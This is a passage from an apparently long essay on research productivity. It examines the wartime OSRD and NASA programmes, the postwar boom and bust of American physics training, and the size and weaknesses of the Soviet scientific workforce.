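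These are differences between places, so they overstate the national gain if research moved from one place to another. Some probably did move, since patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD work. For the country as a whole, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones. Relative to patenting in those countries, American patenting after the war was over 40 percent higher in the most heavily funded technologies than in technologies the OSRD had not funded. American invention shifted towards electronics and communications, but this comparison cannot show whether total American invention increased.

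The OSRD also did not choose its contractors at random, and the lasting gains all occurred in the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. In the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), a podcast interview, Gross replies that these counties were ahead before the war but were not pulling further ahead. This suggests that the later gains did not just continue a prewar trend, but the counties might still have pulled ahead in the 1950s without the contracts, because demand for electronics grew quickly and they already had the expertise that had attracted the OSRD. However, many of the funded technologies had barely existed before the OSRD developed them, so the same clusters probably would not have grown as much without it.

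### The space race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Congress created NASA the following year, and in 1961 President Kennedy promised a Moon landing before the end of the decade. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a draft of their later article, reports that NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4 percent of federal spending. The agency and its contractors employed about 41,000 people in 1960 and 411,000 in 1965, counting all staff and not only researchers. Private contractors employed about nine-tenths of the 1965 workforce and universities under 2 percent.

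The effect of this spending on the economy is hard to measure because NASA looked for industries that were already strong, and these might have grown without it. Kantor and Whalley therefore used a measure of space technology that did not depend on NASA's choices, based on declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the technologies the CIA had described, and classed an industry in a given county as capable of space work if its patents there closely resembled Soviet space technology.

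They followed manufacturing in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. They compared it before and after the start of the space race, between capable and less capable places, and between space industries (electronics and transport equipment) and other industries. If NASA had an effect, the space industries in capable places should show extra growth after 1958. Before 1958, these industries had not been growing unusually fast.

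The published article, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), reports "only modest economic effects". The industries that received the money did expand. In a podcast interview, the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor puts their gains in employment, output and capital at 35 to 50 percent. But other industries in the same county did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. The space industries grew but did not become measurably more productive, since their output rose roughly in line with their workers and equipment. The effects were not much greater around 1990 than in the 1960s and 1970s, although new technology would have had time to spread by then.

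Kantor and Whalley also estimated that each extra dollar spent on the space programme raised output by about 30 cents, a fiscal multiplier of 0.3. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The 2023 draft had put the multiplier at 1.6, about the same as for other spending. Because the estimate fell by a factor of five in revision, it is not very secure. The draft's 77 percent annual return to society drew on the same output estimates, so it is not safe to cite either. The lack of a productivity gain is a firmer result because it appears in both versions.

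Even so, the study could have missed important benefits. It covers contractors in manufacturing but not NASA's own laboratories or its spending at universities, where more of the basic research may have taken place. Comparisons between places also cannot detect the effects of knowledge that spreads across the whole country. For example, if NASA's purchases sped up the development of integrated circuits, factories everywhere could use the better circuits, and the gain would largely cancel out in a comparison between places. The draft cites an estimate that local spillovers are just under half of all spillovers from public R&D.

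### Why the results differ

Kantor attributes the lack of spillovers to the kind of research NASA paid for. He thinks the programme combined existing ideas and sped up their development but added little new knowledge. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the OSRD also focused on applied work and drew on existing science.

The OSRD, however, had much more unexploited science to draw on. Alexander Fleming had reported penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1929, but nobody had produced enough of it for proper trials. Physicists had split uranium only shortly before the war. The principles of radar were well known, but microwave sets were still too primitive for military use. By 1958, the armed forces had been paying for missiles, radar and electronics for over a decade, so NASA's engineers could start from much more advanced technology, but earlier researchers had probably made the easiest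 improvements. If so, the same difficulty exponent β could fit both programmes.

The OSRD's results may also have had more uses afterwards than NASA's. The OSRD worked on dozens of problems for several armed services, and hospitals, airlines and electronics firms could use many of the solutions. NASA had one goal and was its own customer. Its spacecraft also had to work the first time, a standard of reliability that few commercial buyers would have paid for. But breadth alone does not explain the difference, because most of the OSRD's lasting effect on patents came from electrical and electronic technology, and NASA spent heavily on electronics too. The OSRD may have entered the field at a better time, shortly before the civilian market for electronics grew rapidly.

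Competition for engineers is another possible explanation. When the war ended, scientists with new skills became available to civilian employers, whereas NASA hired during a boom, when the military was also buying advanced technology. If NASA's contractors mainly drew engineers away from other useful work, we would expect a low multiplier. Kantor and Whalley found that inventors moved to places with space work, but too few moved to make the national effect much smaller than the local one. Engineers could also have changed projects without moving, which data on where inventors live would not show. Neither pair of economists measured what the engineers would otherwise have worked on.

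The wartime research effort looks more successful than the Moon programme partly because the two studies used different measures. Gross and Sampat counted patents, firms and jobs, while Kantor and Whalley's most negative result concerns productivity. Both found higher employment in the favoured industries. Nobody measured productivity in the wartime clusters, and it might not have risen there either, since patents and productivity often diverge, as Fort and colleagues found for American firms. NASA's own patents also rose, from 21 in 1961 to 256 in 1969, and stayed high after its budget fell.

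### Redirected scientists

We can learn little from either programme about the effect of training more scientists, because both mostly redirected people who were already working. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD research involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists. The war was too short to train many more, and the rapid growth in physics doctorates came afterwards. Gross and Sampat found no sign that counties with more OSRD research later produced more doctorates, though their county data may be too coarse to detect such an effect. The workforce of NASA and its contractors grew tenfold in five years, faster than universities could have educated new engineers, and had shrunk to about 52,000 by 1988.

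Both programmes were huge expansions when measured in effective researchers, but they added far fewer people to the country's scientific workforce. The same scientists received more money, better equipment, a common goal and help with production, all at once. The two cases are therefore tests of funding and organisation, and cannot be used to estimate λ for a larger workforce.

Neither set of results accounts for the research that was given up when scientists were redirected. The OSRD asked companies to take their best researchers off their own problems, and patent records can't show what those researchers would otherwise have invented. Giving up that work was easy to justify in wartime. For the Moon programme, Whalley suggests judging the spending mainly by how much people valued the landing itself.

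## American physics from 1945 to 1975: rapid training and its limits

After the Second World War, the United States began training physicists on a large scale. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012), the historian David Kaiser traced the expansion through doctorates, journals and job registers. From 1890 to 1941, the number of physics doctorates awarded per year had doubled every 13 years on average. From 1945 to 1951, it doubled every 1.7 years, faster than in any other field.

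Part of that speed was recovery from the war, when many students had left physics for the armed forces or weapons research. Hecht reports in *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts* that physics doctorates rose from about 150 a year just before the war to about 500 in 1951. The annual number doubled roughly every six years over that period, still twice as fast as before the war. It stayed between 500 and 600 for the rest of the 1950s, then climbed to about 1,600 by 1970.

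Other fields grew too. The number of American scientists and engineers with doctorates rose by 136 percent, from 45,000 in 1950 to 106,000 in 1963, while the labour force grew by 17 percent.

### What drove the boom

The first students to arrive were veterans. Over two million of them entered higher education after the war, many with federal support under the GI Bill. The baby boom mattered much less, since its first members reached college only in 1964. Universities also added graduate programmes, and the number awarding doctorates in physics rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 by 1970.

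Most of the money came from the military, which had become used to funding university research during the war. In a 2020 lecture, Kaiser cites an estimate that funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold over fifteen years, starting just before the war. The armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme, supplied 96 percent of the funds for academic physics in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. They wanted new technology and a reserve of trained people for the next war.

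Annual doctorates grew less than fourfold over the same fifteen years, so physics expanded far more in effective researchers than in people. The Atomic Energy Commission planned its equipment around the workforce. The slides for the lecture *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser 2020) quote a 1951 memo recommending that the commission build one particle accelerator for every five nuclear physicists who wanted to use one. In 1948 the commission had decided to build two large accelerators because it worried about physicists' morale, although its scientific advisers thought one was enough. American physicists of this period were therefore less likely than most to wait for equipment.

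Growth on this scale was a political choice. British physics doctorates also rose quickly right after the war, but in the decade after Sputnik they grew only as fast as doctorates overall.

### The claimed shortage

American politicians justified much of the later spending with a supposed Soviet lead in training. Their figures came from Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, two Russian émigrés whose research centres the CIA secretly funded. DeWitt's tables seemed to show that the Soviet Union produced two to three times as many graduates a year in science and engineering as the United States. DeWitt and Korol warned against such comparisons, because the two countries' degrees differed and many Soviet students took correspondence courses without laboratory work.

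Officials and journalists repeated the ratio without the warnings. The physicist Hans Bethe used it in radio talks, but in handwritten notes that Kaiser found on the scripts, Bethe wondered where the ratio had come from.

The ratio was also misleading because it covered engineering, agriculture and health but left out mathematics and the natural sciences. Adding those subjects and dropping agriculture and health shrinks the Soviet lead by a factor of ten. In physics, DeWitt's own tables showed the United States ahead by two to one.

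Within a year of Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for education. The act paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when American universities were awarding only about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

Pay showed little sign of a shortage of scientists, either. When employers cannot find enough scientists, they should offer higher salaries, raising scientists' pay relative to that of other workers. *Science, Technology, and Government*, published by the Mises Institute, draws on a study by the economists David Blank and George Stigler to argue that no such rise had occurred. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* (1958) pointed out that some engineers were losing their jobs in that year's recession.

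Still, employers did want physicists. In 1963, the job register of the American Institute of Physics listed 514 openings and 449 applicants. The institute reported in 1964 that in 1960 the country had only 17,300 trained physicists for about 29,000 physics-related jobs, and it expected the gap to reach 20,000 by 1970. Hecht cautions that people without physics degrees may have filled many of these jobs. Much of the demand also depended on the federal budget that paid for the training, so it was a poor guide to how many physicists the country would employ if that budget shrank.

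### Quantum mechanics in large classes

The boom changed what students learned. Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the atomic scale, generally predicts only the probabilities of different measurement results, and physicists still disagree about what this implies about the world. According to Kaiser's *Quantum Legacies* (2020), Robert Oppenheimer taught the subject at Berkeley in the 1930s to about two dozen students at a time, and spent nearly a fifth of the course on questions of interpretation before turning to practical calculations.

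By the mid-1950s, first-year graduate courses in quantum mechanics typically had 40 to 60 students, and those at Berkeley and MIT had over 100. Lecturers now concentrated on calculation, which is easier to teach and mark in a large class. Leonard Schiff's 1949 textbook, which became the standard largely because of its homework problems, covered interpretation in a few pages. Examiners also changed their questions. One Caltech student complained in 1953 that studying the theory's paradoxes had been useless for the oral exam.

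To measure the change, Kaiser collected lecture notes from graduate courses of the 1950s and calculated how much of each course dealt with interpretation. Class sizes were often missing, so he estimated them from the number of doctorates each department awarded four and five years later. The estimates matched the enrolment records that had survived. Courses that took interpretation seriously had 13 students on average and devoted 12.8 percent of their material to it, compared with 39 students and 2.6 percent in the more practical courses.

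Kaiser cites notes from only about nine postwar courses, and small departments may have differed from large ones in other ways. For his second, larger measure, he and several assistants copied all 6,261 homework problems from 33 American graduate textbooks published between 1949 and 1979 and recorded whether each required a calculation or a written answer. Only about 10 percent required students to explain anything in words. That share rose steeply after enrolment collapsed around 1970, and in one 1976 textbook it was more than half.

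Textbooks from other countries fit the same pattern. In Britain and the Soviet Union, where physics enrolment also surged, textbooks had few discussion problems until enrolment fell. In France, West Germany and Austria, which had no such surge, textbooks kept their long chapters on interpretation.

Another possible explanation is wartime work, which had taught many physicists to value quick numerical results. But Lothar Nordheim, who had directed the physics division at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, devoted much of a 1950 course at Duke University, with a dozen students, to interpretation. Kaiser also found no link between how a department taught quantum mechanics and where its graduates went to work, so employers' wishes do not explain the change. The war may well have had some influence, but class size better explains the differences between universities and the reversal in the 1970s.

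The new courses were at least as hard as the old ones. Later editions of Schiff's textbook included problems for first-year graduate students that leading physicists could not have solved ten or twenty years earlier. For most work on nuclei or solids, the skill researchers needed was calculation.

Rapid training harmed research that did not suit large numbers of students. In the early 1950s Berkeley's physics department let go a young theorist who worked on abstract questions in quantum field theory. The department head had no complaint about the theorist's research or teaching, but the topic did not yield enough manageable thesis projects for over 200 graduate students. Such decisions may help explain why few physicists at first took up John Bell's theorem of 1964, which showed how experiments could test some interpretations of quantum mechanics.

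### More pages and narrower fields

Kaiser's *American Physics in the Cold War* reports that the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, grew from about 3,000 pages a year around 1950 to over 30,000 around 1970. His 2012 article gives nearly 5,000 pages for 1951 and over 30,000 for 1974, a roughly sixfold rise rather than a tenfold one. In 1951, the journal had a part-time editor, Samuel Goudsmit, one full-time assistant and two secretaries. By the early 1970s, it had a staff of thirty, including ten physicists working as full-time editors.

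Physicists were publishing more than anyone could read, so they kept to smaller areas. Before the war, Berkeley expected its doctoral students to have a good general knowledge of all of physics. Few departments still asked for this in the 1950s. In the mid-1950s the council of the American Physical Society refused to split the Physical Review because it wanted to keep the discipline together. But in 1963 the journal began to appear in two sections. When subscribers could choose between them two years later, only 45 percent continued to take both. In 1970 it became four separate journals.

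Kaiser also tracked specialisation through the subject index of *Physics Abstracts*, a periodical that summarised articles from the world's physics journals. The index divided nuclear physics into six subcategories in 1955 and 35 in 1965. In 1960, the American Institute of Physics timed how long 36 graduate students took to find fifteen articles using one of several indexes. The students were given the articles' first pages, with titles and authors blacked out, and needed between 1.4 and 6.2 minutes per article, depending on the index.

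Specialisation can raise or lower the productivity of a large workforce. When physicists spread out over more topics, fewer of them repeat one another's work. But they are less likely to hear of a useful result in a neighbouring field, and fewer people are able to judge each paper. In the idea production function, the reduced duplication would raise λ, and the other two effects would lower it. Counts of pages and index headings cannot show whether the gain or the losses were larger.

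### The bust

The boom ended when it lost its funding. By the late 1960s the Vietnam War was straining the federal budget, and Pentagon auditors had concluded that basic research brought the military a poor return. Students and staff protested against military research on campus. In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military application, though it later relaxed the rule. The government also stopped exempting graduate students from the draft.

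| Year | Applicants on the job register | Jobs on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 449 | 514 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 |

These figures, from Kaiser, cover only the jobs and applicants registered with the American Institute of Physics, so they do not mean that only one physicist in twenty found work in 1971. But they show how quickly the market turned. The institute had forecast a shortage of 20,000 physicists for 1970, but there was a surplus instead.

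Students responded within a few years. New physics doctorates fell from about 1,600 a year at the start of the 1970s to about 1,000 at the end, a drop of 37 percent according to Hecht. Kaiser puts the drop from the peak to 1980 at 47 percent. Doctorates in all fields together fell by only 8 percent.

Kaiser compares the boom to a speculative bubble, in which enthusiasm pushes up prices until they no longer reflect any estimate of value. The comparison fits the exaggerated Soviet lead well but the job market less well, because physicists who graduated before the late 1960s did find work, and the collapse came from a change in federal policy that few people had predicted. Long training made the damage worse, since a student who started a doctorate in 1965, when jobs were plentiful, finished around 1970, after the collapse had begun. The same thing happened again after the National Science Foundation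 warned in the 1980s of a coming shortage of scientists and engineers. Physics doctorates rose to a peak in the 1990s, then fell by 26 percent by 2002, and biomedicine had its own glut of postdoctoral researchers.

Growth in published research also slowed, from about 12 percent more articles a year in *Physics Abstracts* between 1945 and 1971 to about 3 percent a year from then until 1999. The number kept growing partly because a fall in new doctorates does not immediately shrink the workforce. Even at 1,000 a year, universities were producing nearly twice as many physicists as in the 1950s, although many left for computing and other fields. *Physics Abstracts* also covered the whole world, so the American bust can explain only part of the slowdown.

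### Discoveries and papers

Physics made great progress in these three decades. Researchers at Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947, and in 1957 three physicists at the University of Illinois explained superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Charles Townes conceived the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, while running a laboratory at Columbia University that received $250,000 a year from the Army. The first laser followed in 1960. New accelerators revealed so many particles that by 1952 physicists joked about discovering one every month.

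The larger cohorts of students cannot explain all of these discoveries. Townes and the inventors of the transistor had earned their doctorates before the war. But Robert Schrieffer was still a graduate student when he worked on superconductivity, and Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, received his doctorate in 1955. The added physicists clearly contributed, although some of the discoveries might have come almost as soon with fewer people and the same generous funding.

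The *Physical Review* had ten times as many pages in 1970 as in 1950, but page counts are a poor measure of how fast physics advanced. Doctoral students had to publish their research, so the number of papers rose with the number of students. In the 1950s and 1960s, *Physics Abstracts* listed nearly twice as many articles from American journals as from Soviet ones, which was close to the ratio of new physics degrees in the two countries. The number of abstracts also grew because the editors scanned more journals, nearly 500 in 1965 compared with about 200 in 1940.

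Such counts can be misleading, as they were in particle physics. Physicists published discoveries of new particles at an exponentially growing rate. Then in 1964 Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently proposed that most of the known particles were combinations of just three kinds of smaller ones, later called quarks. That idea did more for the understanding of matter than the discovery of any single particle on the list, but the pattern it explained was visible only because physicists had found so many particles.

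Papers also differ enormously in influence. Derek Price, a historian of science, proposed that citations follow a power law, in which case no number of citations would be typical of a paper. *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*, published in Physics Today, tested this against more than three million citations and found a modest departure from a pure power law. In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), Cole and Cole examined whose work physicists cite and found that even minor papers relied disproportionately on a few eminent scientists. They doubted that large numbers of average scientists contribute much to progress, which suggests that physics could have shrunk without slowing progress much.

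That inference is too strong. Physicists tend to cite well-known colleagues and seldom cite everyone who built the instruments, checked the measurements or trained the students. It is also hard to predict which students will do important work. Doubling the field doubles the number of important contributors if the newcomers are as able as their predecessors, but adds few if the field had already recruited nearly all of the most able people.

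American physics largely excluded women and Black Americans, and during the boom it became even less open to women. Women's share of physics bachelor's degrees fell from about 16 percent in the 1930s to 4 percent in the 1950s, and their share of doctorates fell from 4 to 2 percent. Departments that needed many more students were choosing them from a narrower part of the population, which probably made the selection effect worse than it had to be.

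## The Soviet Union: a very large workforce short of equipment and open exchange

The Soviet Union eventually built the huge research workforce that American politicians had feared in the 1950s. Its leaders wanted weapons, but they also had ideological reasons. Holloway (2017) explains that the Bolsheviks saw themselves as the true heirs of the Enlightenment, and that science and technology were central to the society they hoped would surpass capitalism. By the 1980s the country had more researchers than any other. Their results varied greatly between fields, which makes the Soviet case useful for studying what holds back a large workforce.

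### Who counted as a scientific worker

*Number of Scientists* (2000), a table taken from official yearbooks, lists 162,500 scientific workers in 1950, 927,700 in 1970 and 1,500,500 in 1986. The number grew by 9 percent a year until 1970 and by 3 percent a year after that. It jumped by 30 percent between 1961 and 1962, so officials may have changed how they counted that year.

Soviet counts of scientists included anyone who had an advanced degree in science or engineering, did research in a scientific institution or taught in higher education, according to Schneider (1994) in *Research and Development Management*. A lecturer who did no research counted in full. The Russian word for science also covers all other scholarship, so the totals probably include historians and philosophers.

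American statistics on researchers cover only scientists and engineers who work in R&D, converted to full-time equivalents. Schneider reports estimates meant to put the Soviet figures on the same basis. By these estimates, the Soviet Union had 10 percent more researchers than the United States in 1965 and about twice as many in 1987. But the Soviet estimate for 1987, 1.65 million, is even higher than the official total for 1986. Schneider thinks it fairer to compare the estimate with all Americans in scientific and engineering jobs, of whom there were 4.6 million in 1988. On that basis the Soviet Union had little more than a third as many. This comparison probably understates the Soviet workforce, since the American figure includes many factory engineers whom the Soviet category left out.

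The growth of the Soviet scientific workforce is more certain than its size. It grew about ninefold between 1950 and 1986, and for a time hiring outpaced training. The share of scientific workers with an advanced degree fell from 33 percent in 1950 to 22 percent in 1965, then recovered to 35 percent by 1986.

### Citations, prizes and productivity

Soviet researchers had a much smaller share of the world's scientific literature than of its scientists. For *The Russians Are Coming!* (1990), Eugene Garfield, founder of the Science Citation Index, searched 4.5 million papers published between 1973 and 1988 and cited at least once. About 180,000 of them, or 4 percent, came from Soviet institutions, and only 892 of these had 50 or more citations.

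The true Soviet share was higher. Garfield could identify a paper as Soviet only if it gave an address, and many Soviet journals printed none. Some secret institutes' only public address was a post-office box number, which the censors did not allow in print. Even a share of 8 percent would be low for a country that, by the broad Soviet definition, employed about a quarter of the world's researchers.

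Soviet scientists also won few Nobel Prizes. Before 1991, seven won the prize in physics, one in chemistry and none in medicine. All eight did their prize-winning work before about 1960, when the workforce was less than a quarter of its later size. This count somewhat understates what the larger workforce achieved, because prizes often come years after the work and nobody can win one for classified research. Zhores Alferov, for example, shared the physics prize in 2000 for work on semiconductors he had done in the Soviet Union.

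Soviet productivity growth slowed sharply while the scientific workforce expanded. The table combines the official count of scientific workers with the estimates of output and total factor productivity (TFP) that Allen (2001) uses in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*.

| Growth per year | Scientific workers | Output | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 8.1% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| 1960–70 | 10.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
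| 1970–75 | 5.7% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| 1975–80 | 2.3% | 2.6% | −0.4% |
| 1980–85 | 1.7% | 2.0% | −0.5% |

Between 1955 and 1965 the number of scientific workers tripled, while TFP growth was slightly slower in the 1960s than in the 1950s. Research productivity therefore fell by about two-thirds in ten years. At the American rate of decline, 5 percent a year, it would have fallen by 40 percent. The comparison is rough, because the American figure uses effective researchers and the Soviet one uses headcount. The Soviet economy could also raise its productivity by copying foreign technology, which required fewer discoveries of its own.

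After 1970, TFP stopped growing and then fell. Weak research alone can't explain the fall, because in the idea production function even a few researchers add something to technology. It can only bring growth close to zero. Allen attributes much of the decline to bad investment and exhausted mines. Between 1975 and 1985, productivity fell by 21 percent in the oil industry and 24 percent in coal, as old deposits ran down and the state spent vast sums on replacements in Siberia. In iron and steel, planners modernised old mills when they should have built new ones. The industry's capital grew by 55 percent, but its output grew by only 10 percent.

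Economists have also disputed whether TFP growth slowed at all. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for the country's high investment and education. But its model could explain the slowdown in output growth even if TFP grew at a constant rate. In the model, Soviet industry had trouble replacing workers with machines, so each additional machine added less to output once spare workers ran out.

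Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found that Easterly and Fischer's equation mistakenly let the level of technology jump at the start of each decade. Correcting the error changed the results substantially. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, lists the corrected growth rates of total factor productivity (TFP), which fall from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to 1.35 in the 1960s, 0.61 in the 1970s and −0.14 in the 1980s. These estimates are much less precise than the original ones. In their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), Easterly and Fischer accepted the correction but still found that machines were a poor substitute for workers. According to Saul, their revised model also shows a steep decline in TFP growth. The newest study, Kukić's *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth* (2023), is more favourable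 to Soviet technology. It separates the efficiency of labour from that of capital and finds that labour efficiency rose strongly for most of the postwar period.

If TFP growth did slow, research institutions do not easily explain it, because they hardly changed around 1970. Allen suggests that the arms race drew researchers away from civilian work. The number of new civilian prototypes that industry brought into use each year fell between the 1960s and 1985, and the defence ministries took most of the additional technical staff in the last decade of that period. However, according to a summary of Easterly and Fischer's article quoted on the blog Nintil, civilian research grew substantially after 1959. Both claims can be true if civilian research grew early on and military research took most of the later increase. Unchanged institutions can also do more damage over time, because poor innovation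 mattered less while the country could still grow by moving peasants into factories.

### Strong theory and weak experiments

The biochemist Zhores Medvedev wrote in a book review, *A Study for Sovietologists, Not Scientists*, that Soviet science had performed so poorly that it became nearly irrelevant. American physicists had more respect for it, at least for its theorists. The CIA's *A Study of Soviet Science* (1985) draws on interviews with nearly 100 American physical scientists, from about ten fields, who knew Soviet research from visits, conferences and journals. The agency checked their answers against accounts by Soviet scientists and several other surveys.

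The Americans thought the best Soviet theorists were equal to Western ones in every field of physical science. They particularly admired Soviet work in mathematics, astrophysics and the physics of turbulence, plasmas and lasers. They thought the best Soviet experimenters were as able as their Western colleagues, but Soviet experimental results were generally weaker.

Interviewees linked this weakness to particular equipment. Research on the surfaces of materials requires an ultrahigh vacuum, which Soviet laboratories could rarely produce, and Soviet physicists were almost absent from the field. Poor vacuum and cooling technology also limited their work at very low temperatures. The most common research computer, the BESM-6, was about as powerful as a widely used American personal computer, and Soviet computers often broke down.

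If equipment was the bottleneck, Soviet theorists should also have fallen behind wherever they depended on it, and the interviews suggest that they did. Soviet physicists contributed little to calculations of how electrons move through solids or to simulations in theoretical particle physics, both of which require a lot of computing power. Soviet experimenters should also have done better once they had good equipment, and several of the Americans had seen this happen. Soviet visitors to Western experiments quickly became full members of the team, although they had never used such instruments before. Some Soviet institutes published markedly more after they obtained Western-built equipment. However, the CIA gives no figures for this increase, and the institutes that managed to get foreign instruments may already have been better than the rest.

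Education is another possible cause of the contrast. Everyone the CIA asked agreed that young Soviet scientists were generally better trained in mathematics than Americans. Their training helped them solve equations by hand that Americans would have given to a computer, and get accurate results from weak machines. This explains part of the Soviet strength in theory, but not why Soviet physicists were missing from research on surfaces.

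The most talented students may also have avoided experimental work. Theory had more prestige and the toughest competition for places, and it paid better until a reform shortly before the interviews. If theory attracted most of the talent, experiments would have suffered even in well-equipped laboratories. The Americans' high opinion of the best Soviet experimenters counts against this, although it is little guide to the average ones. The equipment shortage was itself one reason students preferred theory.

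Good equipment did not guarantee good science, though. The Soviet Union's huge fleet of oceanographic research ships collected vast amounts of data, but the results did not greatly impress Western scientists. The interviews provide little information about most Soviet researchers, because they dealt mainly with the institutes of the Academy of Sciences, the country's leading research organisation. All the Soviet academies together employed only about 10 percent of the scientific workforce.

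### Why money did not buy equipment

Soviet scientists told the CIA that the main difficulty in starting a new project was getting the necessary people and equipment entered in the state plan, not getting funding. An American who chaired a conference in the Soviet Union found that the host institute could not print the proceedings because the five-year plan had not allotted it enough paper.

American laboratories could order instruments and spare parts from private companies. Soviet institutes had to build and repair much of their own equipment. At some institutes, as many as half the staff were technicians who did this work. Institutes also traded equipment with one another unofficially. The Institute for Nuclear Physics in Novosibirsk set up a large workshop and earned money by making small accelerators for medical use.

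Both of the usual measures would therefore overstate Soviet research input. Headcount exaggerates how many people had time for research, and a count of effective researchers does not reflect that an institute with enough roubles for a spectrometer often could not buy one. Postwar American physicists, by contrast, seldom had to wait for equipment.

More staff could sometimes make up for missing equipment. The main Soviet institutes had between 500 and several thousand employees. Soviet laboratories sometimes beat American ones to a result because they could put so many people on the problem. In materials science, Soviet researchers measured the properties of one new compound after another, and Western scientists used the data. The CIA still rated these institutes' productivity as low by American standards.

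### Directors for life

An institute's director decided which projects went ahead, who worked on them and who could attend conferences abroad. Directors often kept their posts for life. Junior scientists could not easily challenge them, even on technical questions. One Soviet scientist described the effect on younger colleagues as "like ice on the water". The geologist Vladimir Belousov, for example, suppressed work on plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, after most Western geologists had accepted it.

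Directors owed much of this power to the way the state paid for research. *Science in the New Russia*, an article by the historian Loren Graham in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a system in which the Academy distributed its budget from the top in block grants. Researchers could not apply for their own grants, and no panel of outside experts compared their proposals. A young scientist who disagreed with the director had no other source of money. Moving to another institute was also difficult, because scientists needed official permission to live in another city.

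An excellent director could use the same powers to protect unusual work. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza ran a world-famous institute in Moscow and also managed the Soviet liquid-oxygen industry. American visitors noticed that Soviet scientists with their director's support found it easier to pursue an unfashionable idea for many years than they would have in the United States. Most of these projects led nowhere, but they reduced the risk that everyone would work on the same popular topics.

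Able people had trouble rising if they lacked administrative skill or the right background. The local Communist Party secretary and the personnel department helped the director choose new staff, and often gave more weight to party membership or nationality than to scientific ability. Many technical schools rejected Jewish applicants regardless of ability. The CIA found no firm evidence that this discrimination had yet reduced scientific output, perhaps because so many other candidates were available.

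Vladilen Letokhov, the laser physicist at the top of Garfield's list of most-cited Soviet scientists, thought the workforce had outgrown the supply of talent. In *How to rebuild Russian science* (1999), he recalls colleagues who could not explain the aim of their research and passed this off as a sign of how fundamental it was. A doctorate entitled a scientist's family to an extra ten square metres of housing, a strong incentive in a country of tiny flats. If he is right, expansion greatly lowered the average ability of Soviet scientists. But his evidence is a leading scientist's memory of weaker colleagues rather than a measurement, and poor equipment and bad management could have made capable people look incompetent.

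### Secrecy and duplication

Secrecy worsened the duplication of research that central planning should have prevented. Every article had to pass several committees, including a party censor and a censor who looked for military information, so scientists cut their own papers heavily before submitting them. A supervisor had to approve each use of a photocopier. Soviet scientists asked American colleagues for copies of Soviet papers, and some did not know about relevant research in their own institute.

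The state tried to solve this problem with a network of thousands of organisations that collected, translated and summarised scientific literature, but these could not replace informal contact. Many theorists had no office and worked at home, coming to their institute only once or twice a week, so they seldom met the experimenters who might have tested their ideas. Scientists in Moscow were less affected by these barriers because they could hear new results at seminars, though usually only people from a few leading institutes attended.

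In the idea production function, poor communication lowers the parallel-effort exponent λ, since a hundred isolated groups will discover many of the same things. It also makes earlier discoveries less useful to later researchers. Secrecy also protected bad work from criticism, and Letokhov repeats a joke that officials kept research secret to hide how poor it was.

Large projects suffered because institutes belonged to different ministries and were reluctant to cooperate when it was unclear who would get the credit. Soviet physicists usually finished their big particle accelerators after Western laboratories had explored the same range of energies.

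### Teaching apart from research

Universities did most of the teaching, while the Academy's institutes did about half of the country's fundamental research. Active researchers rarely met students, university lecturers lost touch with current research, and many graduates needed a lot of retraining before an institute could use them.

As the institutes grew, Letokhov writes, the best scientists also left provincial universities for academic and defence institutes, mostly in Moscow. After the war the government had to found a new school, the Moscow Physical-Technical Institute, because the universities could no longer train enough good physicists. A rapidly growing country that takes its best scientists out of teaching gains research now but loses able researchers later. American universities avoided part of this problem because the same people taught and did research, although their classes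 became very large.

### Why factories ignored inventions

A discovery raises productivity only if someone uses it, and Soviet factory managers had good reasons not to. They earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and they risked losing them if they interrupted production to install a new process. Buyers tended to get most of the benefit of a better product because of how prices were set, which left little for the factory that had developed it. Allen takes these arguments from the economist Joseph Berliner, who also noted that separate institutes did most industrial research and often produced designs that factories could not use.

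Giving factories their own research departments did not solve the problem. The organisation that made two-thirds of the country's oilfield equipment switched its research facilities to ordinary production when demand for drilling rigs was high. From about 1970, the government combined some institutes and factories into associations, but after fifteen years the CIA judged them a failure. Ministries could order a factory to adopt an invention, but managers often ignored the order.

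Allen warns against overstating this. Cement plants experimented constantly with their kilns and chimneys, and productivity in the industry rose. But such small improvements come from people who run the plant. A new process from an outside laboratory interrupts production for longer and is more likely to fail.

### Lysenko and the loss of genetics

Officials could also impose a scientific error on an entire field. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's support, rejected genetics and taught that plants pass on traits they acquire during their lives. In 1948 the authorities made this doctrine official. Geneticists lost their posts, and universities stopped teaching their subject. MIT Technology Review's *Peering in at Soviet Science* puts Lysenko's reign at thirty years. It ended in the 1960s, after Western farmers outperformed Soviet ones and Western biologists gathered overwhelming evidence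 for genes.

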